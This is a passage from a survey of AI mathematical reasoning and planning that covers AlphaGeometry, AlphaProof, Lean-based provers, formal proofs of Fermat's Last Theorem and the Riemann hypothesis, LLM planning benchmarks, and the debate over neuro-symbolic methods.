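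AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems, compared with 27 for AlphaGeometry. With the original search method, AlphaGeometry2 solves 38, so the shared searches account for four of the 15 additional problems. The cause of the other 11 is less clear, but much of the gain may come from AlphaGeometry2's ability to express 44 of the problems, compared with about 33 for AlphaGeometry.

AlphaGeometry2 still depends on trying many suggestions. Its symbolic engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems. On the 26 that need added points, the system solves two when it tries only the language model's most probable suggestion and nine when it tries 32 varied ones. Google DeepMind used the system for the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad because the Lean library behind its other prover, AlphaProof, lacked much of the necessary geometry, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with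 reinforcement learning*.

Later systems achieved similar scores in different ways. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry solved 43 of the 50 with a language model and an engine about 100 times faster than its predecessor (*Seed-Prover*, 2025). InternGeometry solved 44 after training on only 13,000 examples (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It proposes intermediate facts as well as points, and can exchange messages with the engine up to 200 times in each of 256 attempts. HAGeo solved the geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 within 20 seconds each, but its published results don't include the full set of 50.

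### How much the network contributed

AlphaGeometry's language model raised the number of problems solved from 14, with the engine alone, to 25, but HAGeo also solved 25 using random points and a better engine. Extra attempts probably don't explain HAGeo's result. Trinh and colleagues ran the hand-written rules on 250 processors for an hour and a half per problem. Even at five minutes per run, that allows 4,500 attempts, more than HAGeo's 4,096, yet those rules solved only 18 problems. When AlphaGeometry kept only eight sets of points, it solved 21 problems while testing at most about 3,900 suggestions.

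A better engine is a more likely explanation, although HAGeo's engine solves only one more problem than AlphaGeometry's when neither adds points. Some improvements, such as reasoning about identical points, may help only after a program has added a point. The engine's speed also lets it finish larger diagrams within the time limit. The published experiments don't separate these effects, because none tests AlphaGeometry's original engine with random points or HAGeo's engine with AlphaGeometry's language model.

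Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenesisGeo*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They ran HAGeo's sampling method and a trained network on the same engine:

| How the program adds points | Original 30 | 95 IMO problems | HAGeo-409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo's method, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Network trained on text | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Network trained on text and diagrams | 29 | 63 | 278 |

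Adding points made a very large difference, but a network chose them only slightly better than the numerical rules did. The search budgets were also unequal, since the network's search could examine up to about 34,000 suggestions. On the largest set, the engine mattered more than the network. With the same sampling method and number of attempts, AlphaGeometry2's engine solved 231 of the 409 problems, while this engine solved 270.

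Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, give the network more credit. Their system, TongGeometry, solved 101 of 225 olympiad problems with its engine alone and 183 with its networks. But the engine-only run added no points to the diagrams. As with the independent-set program, comparing the networks with random choices or simple rules would be more informative.

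The original 30 problems are too few to rank the best systems. HAGeo's engine solves 15 of them without adding points, so only the other 15 test how well a program adds them. HAGeo's lead over adding points at random comes from three of those 15. On HAGeo-409, its lead is 59 problems at 2,048 attempts, which is much stronger evidence that the numerical rules help.

AlphaGeometry's network learned from random diagrams where to add points, so people didn't have to devise rules for this, as they did for HAGeo. These scores don't measure that advantage. Adding points at random doesn't require such rules either, but it solved far fewer of the harder problems than HAGeo's rules did.

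### Why other fields may differ

Geometry suits random and rule-based guessing unusually well. A few basic operations produce most of the useful points, and a program can test a coincidence by calculating coordinates. Once a point is added, the engine quickly finds nearly everything that follows from the new diagram. In other areas of mathematics, the missing step may be an unfamiliar formula, definition or intermediate theorem. A program can sometimes test such a guess on numerical examples, but there may be no short list of constructions to choose from.

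Ju and Dong (2026) point out in *AI for Mathematics* that programs like AlphaGeometry may not transfer to other areas without substantial changes, because they depend on an engine built for one field and on the ability to generate large amounts of training data. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* notes that AlphaGeometry's rules cannot state that an object merely exists, although such statements are common in more advanced mathematics.

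## Language models and machine-checked proof, 2020–2026

In geometry, a theorem prover can choose from a short list of constructions, but a step in algebra or number theory may use any known theorem and any expression, so the choices are unlimited. Since 2020, researchers have used language models to suggest steps and formal languages such as Lean to reject the invalid ones.

### Why proof search explodes

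For every whole number n, there is a prime number greater than n. The usual proof of this theorem uses n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so its smallest prime factor must be greater than n.

The rest of the proof is routine once a program has the expression n! + 1, but factorials don't appear in the theorem. A program that started from n, 1 and 2 and used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and powers could write 864 expressions with two operations and about 31 million with five, none of which would contain a factorial.

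Each step in a proof can also use an earlier theorem. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, count more than 255,000 proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so there are about 1.7×10^16 ways to pick three of these theorems in order, before deciding what to apply them to.

### What Lean checks

The programmer Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A user states a theorem and proves it with tactics, which are commands that change the current goal. After each tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the known facts and the remaining goals. The tactics build a complete formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

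In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair (p, q), where p is a proof of P and q is a proof of Q. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the first statement into a proof of the second. A function that takes (p, q) and returns (q, p) therefore proves that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The kernel only has to confirm that the function returns a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, so it would reject one that returned (p, q) unchanged.

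The suggestions can therefore come from a neural network that is often wrong. But the kernel doesn't check that a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalising mathematics, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it. Other errors, such as a condition that no number satisfies, would make a statement trivial to prove.

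### Suggesting one step at a time

In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI introduced GPT-f, which worked in Metamath, an older formal language. Its language model takes a goal and generates several possible next steps, including any expressions they need. A checker discards invalid steps, and a search program selects which of the resulting goals to work on next. This reduces an infinite number of choices to a handful, but a step the proof needs may not be among them.

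OpenAI later applied the method to Lean and retrained the model on proofs that the search had found. The retrained model proved 36.6% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems stated in formal languages.

HyperTree Proof Search, which Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2022, made better use of the many steps that split a goal into parts. To prove "P and Q", a program has to prove both, but it can work on them separately. If each proof needs five steps, with 10 choices per step, searching for them separately means trying up to 10^5 sequences for each, or 200,000 in total. Searching for a single ten-step proof could mean trying 10^10 sequences.

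The parts of a proof sometimes depend on each other. For example, a program can prove a ≤ c by finding some b with a ≤ b and b ≤ c, but it has to choose b before it can treat the two inequalities as separate goals.

Lample and colleagues reported that their system proved 65.4% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems after training only on human proofs, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f. Further training on the proofs it found for those theorems raised its score to 82.6%. The system reached 41.0% on miniF2F.

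### AlphaProof learns from 80 million statements

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's training loop to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes a network with 3 billion weights that reads the proof state, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The network was trained first on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib.

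AlphaZero could generate all its training games from one starting position, but mathematics has no equivalent, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. Far too few existed in Lean, and the researchers therefore trained a Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean, beginning with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. To produce more training examples, the model retranslated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and the researchers kept each new translation that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the existing one. The model eventually turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements.

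Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the model translated 60% correctly with one attempt each, but only 33% of those in combinatorics. AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statement. The training system chose at random whether AlphaProof should attempt a proof or a disproof. It favoured statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed longer searches for those AlphaProof had failed to solve.

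AlphaProof's tree search differs from AlphaZero's in several ways. It never commits to a move, because a prover can always go back. It samples more tactics from the network at states it visits often, so a step that was missing at first may appear later. When a goal splits into parts, it estimates the length of the longest part's proof rather than the total length. If one tactic leaves parts needing 3 and 9 steps and another leaves two parts needing 6 each, the estimates are 9 and 6, so the search favors the second tactic. It then works first on the part that looks hardest, since the attempt fails if any part has no proof.

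The main training took the equivalent of about 80,000 days on one Google AI chip, and translating the problems took another 100,000. Training made the later searches much shorter. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 rounds of search, while early versions could not solve that many even with far more rounds.

### Training on variants of a hard problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate theorems. For a claim about all whole numbers, an easy variant might cover only the even ones. The program uses promising variants to produce more, for up to 15 rounds, until it has hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and keeps attempting the original problem. It can learn useful techniques from the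 easy variants first. DreamCoder similarly depended on having some tasks it could already solve.

These are the shares of problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing:

| Computing per problem | miniF2F | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam university contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
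| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Letting AlphaProof search for 12 hours instead of two minutes took 360 times as much computing but raised its score on Olympiad problems by only 10.5 percentage points. Such a small gain would be expected if every extra step in a proof multiplies the work. With the largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

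### The 2024 Olympiad

Experts translated the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 Olympiad into Lean by hand. Four of the five required contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. For these, a Gemini model generated hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one for up to 10 minutes. This removed 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

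AlphaProof then proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, training for two to three days on variants of each. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaProof failed on the two combinatorics problems, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems and do not have them translated into a formal language.

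### Writing the whole proof and repairing it

A language model can instead write an entire Lean proof before Lean checks any of it. Baldur pioneered this approach in 2023 in another formal language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 later used it in Lean. Kripner and Straka point out that such a model must infer how each step changes the proof state, which Lean would otherwise report. But developers can use any strong language model without building a search program around it.

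This approach doesn't avoid combinatorial explosion. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it writes a correct 20-step proof in about 12% of attempts, and 32 independent attempts have a 98% chance of including a correct one. For a 100-step proof, that chance falls below 0.1%, and the model would need about 38,000 attempts on average to produce a correct proof.

Error messages can make a large difference. If Lean reports the first mistake and the model rewrites only that step, a 100-step proof needs about 11 corrections on average. But this works only when a bad step causes an error, and Lean reports no error for a valid step that brings the proof no closer to completion.

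Developers can also use the error messages in training. Normally a failed proof counts as entirely wrong. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) gave a model more credit for the steps before the first error than for those after it. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on miniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%, but made no difference on ProofNet, a set of university-level problems.

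Provers that write whole proofs now score highly. Kripner and Straka report that Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 88.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which relies heavily on feedback from Lean, reached 99.6%, matching AlphaProof's best score.

### What explicit tree search still adds

Kripner and Straka rebuilt AlphaProof's method on a small scale in October 2026. Their system, NanoProof, solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each. They estimate that it used about 90 times less computation than HyperTree Proof Search and over 10,000 times less than AlphaProof.

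In one of their runs, duplicate suggestions reduced the number of options at 32% of states, and 18% of the otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the search was already trying to prove. Making the suggestions start differently added 2 percentage points with a small search budget. This was the only technique they tested by removing it, so the results don't show how much the tree search contributed. They consider it an open question whether small models with tree search can match large general models at equal cost.

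Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, provide more evidence. Their system, Reap, also follows AlphaProof, and uses a network with 1.7 billion weights. With its settings, the network suggests six tactics for a new state, six more after about 150 visits and another six after about 470. A second network picks out theorems from Mathlib that might be useful. In November 2026 they reported these results on miniF2F's 244 test problems, with 32 attempts per problem:

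| Version of Reap | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system, up to 8,192 rounds of search per attempt | 195 |
| Up to 512 rounds of search per attempt | 188 |
| No value function | 193 |
| Theorems chosen by a rule-based program, SineQuoNon | 185 |
| Theorems chosen by another rule-based program, MePo | 165 |

With sixteen times as much search, the system solved only seven more problems, and the value function accounted for two. The better of the two rule-based programs came within ten problems of the network that selects theorems. However, even the version with the least search could use over 16,000 rounds per problem across its 32 attempts. Wang and colleagues did not test the network without any search, which Silver and colleagues did for Go.

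Learning from its own proofs cut Reap's average proof from 21.7 steps to 5.2 and its average search tree from about 2,400 states to 119, on 151 problems that it could solve both before and after this training. But the steps became longer and more complicated, and the typical time Lean took to run one rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. Many Lean tactics are small symbolic solvers. For example, one called linarith looks for a combination of known inequalities that proves the goal. Some of the work had therefore moved from the tree search into the tactics.

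Kimina-Prover-RL, a whole-proof model of the same size, solved 76.6% of the problems in 32 attempts, compared with Reap's 79.9%. Reap's lead is small, given that it can search for thousands of rounds in each attempt and that its theorem selector is a separate network with about 8 billion weights. Pythagoras-Prover, a whole-proof model with 4 billion weights, scored 86.1%.

### Olympiad gold in natural language

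In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without using Lean or any other formal tool. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which then needed days of computing.

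These models may try and abandon many ideas as they write out their reasoning, but no symbolic program manages the search. No symbolic program checked the proofs either, so people had to grade them. That is practical for six problems with short solutions, but much harder when models produce research papers in bulk.

According to Xena, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Even when a paper has Lean code, someone has to check what that code proves. About 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results.

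### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that this took 11 days and produced 13.4 million lines of code. Kevin Buzzard, who wrote the post and has a five-year grant to formalise a more modern proof, compiled the code and confirmed that it proves the right statement.

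The model followed a proof that mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s, so the result added nothing new to mathematics. But it showed that a model can fill in every detail of an argument that runs to thousands of pages. According to a technical report by Anthropic, the code contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting results, but most of it is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, so other projects can't easily build on it.

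In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a careless effort would probably do lasting damage.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all its other zeros have real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI model, Claude.

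Nobody could read a proof of that length in a reasonable time, so confidence in it depended on the computer checks. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four tests:

- The statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
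- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that other developers had written in different programming languages.

The last test guards against errors in Lean itself. Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

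Checking a proof was far easier than searching for one. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker accepted the full exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker took just over three minutes on 64 threads. By comparison, checking the Pythagorean triples proof had taken about 16,000 processor-hours.

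*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks that also passed, covering the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems, and six checkers accepted it. This is less than half a percent of the original's 17 million lines, most of which were therefore unnecessary.

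People can check the proof much better than they can understand it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the version of 22 November was still a working draft. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, which it does not fully prove. For those claims, readers still have to rely on the Lean code.

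The Riemann hypothesis was also an easy case for the first test, because its Lean statement is only a few lines long and uses definitions that experts had already reviewed. Other theorems need much longer definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Xena reports that the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and reports no known claim that anyone has checked them carefully. A mistake in those definitions could make the code prove a slightly different theorem, and no proof checker would detect it.

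### Proofs about software

Lean can also check proofs about computer programs. People have proved that some compilers, operating-system cores and cryptographic programs are correct, but each project took a great deal of expert work, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026). Language models can now speed up this work. If a bug makes a property false, though, someone has to fix the bug before the property can be proved.

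Such proofs cover only the properties that someone has written down. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size does not show that its results are correct or that it is safe with larger inputs.

Yao tested whether explicit search helps in writing verified programs, using a benchmark of 423 tasks. Each task asked for a program and a Lean proof that the program meets its specification. In the simplest set-up, a language model wrote code, read Lean's error messages, searched Mathlib and tried again. GPT-5.4 completed 95.0% of the tasks this way, with up to 50 model calls per task.

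Yao then had a language model direct a tree search that could start several lines of work and return to the most promising one. The better of two versions solved more of the moderately difficult tasks than the simple loop did, and processed less text. The simple loop did better on the hardest tasks, where continuing one line of work uninterrupted helped.

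## Language models with symbolic tools, and the argument over what their success shows, 2019–2026

Many systems now use a loop like Yao's, in which a language model corrects its work using error messages, often from Python or a set of tests instead of Lean. Researchers disagree about how much of these systems' success is due to the model and how much to the symbolic programs it calls. The most useful evidence comes from giving models similar problems with and without those programs.

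### A model proposes plans and a checker tests them

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models could not plan by themselves. On a set of standard planning tasks, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal.

The researchers also tried misleading names in Blocksworld, the task of rearranging stacks of blocks. Renaming makes no difference to a symbolic planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels. With one worked example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 48% of the 600 ordinary tasks but 1.3% of the renamed ones, and GPT-4's score fell from 34% to 4%. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably recalling plans similar to those in their training text.

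They also had a theoretical reason. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, but a hard problem may need far more computation than an easy one. This argument works best against a model that answers immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first can use more computation on harder problems, and the strongest models now do this.

GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at finding them. One task was to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points had the same colour. GPT-4 did worse when it criticised and revised its own colourings, because it sometimes replaced a correct colouring with a wrong one.

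Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the checking to symbolic programs. In their framework, LLM-Modulo, the model generates a plan and the checkers test it against the rules of the task. If the plan fails, the model receives feedback and generates another. The feedback may be only that the plan is wrong, or it may list every error, for example that step 3 picks up a block with another block on top of it.

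Within 15 rounds, this loop solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks and 70% of a set of delivery tasks, but only about 10% of the renamed Blocksworld tasks. If every attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, and a 4% chance would solve almost half the renamed ones. The model must therefore have kept failing on the same tasks, despite the checker's messages. The checker prevents the loop from returning an invalid plan, but a task remains unsolved if the model never suggests a valid one.

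Kambhampati and colleagues accepted that a symbolic planner can need orders of magnitude less computation on problems it can handle. They intended the loop for problems that are hard to describe in a planner's language, such as organising a trip with a fixed budget and a variety of sights. On a travel-planning test, the best earlier methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on 0.7% of requests. The loop succeeded on about six times as many, which is still only about 4%.

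### Newer models plan without tools

The claim that language models can't plan soon became outdated. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several generations of models on 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. Each model received a formal description of the task and had to write a complete plan without using tools. A separate program checked the plans. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a commonly used earlier benchmark.

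The symbolic planners, LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per task. For the last column, the researchers replaced every name with a random string:

| Program | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

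Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. In Spanner and Childsnack, Gemini solved 89 of 90 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Spanner is hard for planners that use FF's heuristic, because the heuristic ignores that each spanner works only once. The worker can pick up every spanner on the way, and a model that uses this strategy hardly needs to search.

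Gemini recognised four of the eight domains even with random names. Its written reasoning often identified Sokoban, for example, from the structure of the rules. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names, and it also solved seven fewer overall in the four it did recognise. Familiarity with well-known puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

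Some valid plans were very long, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory.

Planning ability improves unevenly, at least in smaller models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion weights on eight kinds of question. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at judging single steps, such as which actions are possible now, but showed much smaller gains on questions about what a long series of steps could achieve.

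One such question is whether any sequence of actions can reach a given state. In the 8-puzzle, no sequence of moves can swap two tiles and leave everything else in place. Trying a few moves won't show this, because the answer depends on the whole search space. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for recording visited states and dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use the files were no more accurate overall with them than with ordinary written reasoning. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models, which may not have the same weakness.

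### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, swapping two groups of checkers, and crossing a river. They compared the reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered directly.

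On small puzzles, the versions that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both scored close to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

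In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus contrasted these failures with Herbert Simon's success on the same problem in 1957. Marcus acknowledged that the argument is weakened by the fact that ordinary people have similar limits.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. One objection was that the full list of moves might not fit in the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 discs (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191 moves). However, the models were already failing at around eight discs, which require 255 moves. Lawsen suggested that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit.

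In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight discs the first wrong move usually came around move 40. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still failed at about eight discs. The length of the answer is therefore not the main explanation for the failures.

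Lawsen's objection to the river puzzle was stronger. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, no solution exists, yet the models had scored zero for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases, but pointed out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

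Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could solve the river-crossing puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is over. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Its failures on this puzzle depended more on how hard a solution was to find than on how long the solution was.

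### Small errors in long solutions

Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are long, but a simple rule determines every move, so a solver that knows the rule needs no search. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that the pattern of language models' failures on the puzzle fits a build-up of small random errors. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it has a 77% chance of completing 255 moves, but at 99% the chance is under 8%.

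Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out a similar explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, but the failures persisted. This removes randomness from the choice of tokens, but a network can still make small mistakes without it.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that error correction can keep a language model's mistakes from ruining a long solution. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER prompts a small language model for one move at a time, and ordinary software collects answers until one leads by a set number of votes. The software also discards answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format.

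Suppose each answer has a 99% chance of being right, and all the wrong answers agree with each other. The chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

0.01^k / (0.99^k + 0.01^k).

With a required lead of three votes, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, so the full solution has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing no errors. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. The researchers divided the task into steps in advance, so the experiment tested whether models could carry out a long solution, not whether they could find one.

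The models in Apple's study are also old now, and the strongest models in Cheng and Ling's 2026 tests solved long sliding puzzles without tools.

### Writing code instead of moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. In a small number of trials, the models did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The solution has 32,767 moves, but the program only has to state the rule for moving a stack, which the computer then applies without mistakes. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) gave models a Python interpreter and a place to store notes, and reports large improvements on Apple's river-crossing and Blocksworld puzzles.

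*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes how such systems usually work. At each turn the model writes either ordinary text or code. A separate program runs the code and returns the output or an error message. It also keeps the values of any variables, so the model can build on earlier calculations.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) explains why running code lets a model do things it could not do in text alone. A few lines of code can start a calculation far too long to write out. For example, a short program can try all 2^20 (about a million) assignments to a formula with 20 variables almost instantly. Writing out those checks would take many times more than the 65,536 tokens that Gemini 3.1 Pro could use for its reasoning. A model can also use code to check an answer it has guessed.

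Running code does not remove combinatorial explosion. For a formula with 100 variables, a language model would need to call a SAT solver or find a method that suits the formula.

Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately excluded tools, comparing this to an exam in which students have to integrate by hand although software could give the answer. Excluding tools is reasonable for measuring what a model can do unaided, but it shows little about what a complete system can do. They also doubted that a model unable to follow a long series of steps could write complex code. But a program can be much shorter than the list of steps it produces, so a model can write the program correctly even if it would make a mistake in the full list.

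### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

The dispute over how to interpret these results began before the experiments. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argued that general methods which can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He argued that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

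Sutton's essay names two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power, search and learning. It therefore does not oppose search, and it cites Deep Blue's victory as an example of what search can do. Deep Blue is an imperfect example because people designed its scoring formula. Stockfish fits the argument better because it still uses search but now scores positions with a neural network.

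Sutton still objects to most hybrids. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), he says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection applies most clearly to handwritten rules about how to solve a problem, and less clearly to the rules of chess or Lean's kernel, which define a legal move or a valid proof but leave the program to find one.

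The same article reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, but it doesn't give his reasons. One difficulty is that backpropagation needs errors that change smoothly, while a logical rule is either true or false. DeepProbLog avoids this by using probabilities. AlphaProof doesn't need to send corrections back through Lean, because it learns from which proofs Lean accepts. LeCun's objection may therefore apply to some hybrid designs but not all.

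Most members of a leading AI association who answered a 2025 survey thought that neural networks alone could not match human intelligence. A survey of opinion is weak evidence, but some experimental results also favour hybrids. The robotics researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American about a system that answers questions about pictures, such as whether one object is behind another. A neural network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. A hybrid that used a network only to recognise the objects, and a symbolic program to reason about them, needed a tenth as many. With 1% of the examples, the hybrid was still 92% accurate.

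### Is Claude Code a hybrid?

In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the agent vindicated neuro-symbolic AI. He pointed to a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, much of it a large set of if–then rules, though he also called the symbolic code a mess. He argued that Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling (larger models and more training data).

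A speaker at the World Science Festival made the same argument about the software around language models. The obvious reply is that almost every computer program contains if–then rules, and that ordinary software around a model is not symbolic reasoning. A reader commenting on Marcus's post pointed out that simple text matching was already flagging unsuitable output from GPT-3. If that made GPT-3 neuro-symbolic, then being neuro-symbolic could not explain why Claude Code is better than GPT-3. Kambhampati and colleagues, who support hybrids, also thought that some systems did not deserve to be called neuro-symbolic, such as a model that merely translates a problem and hands it to a solver.

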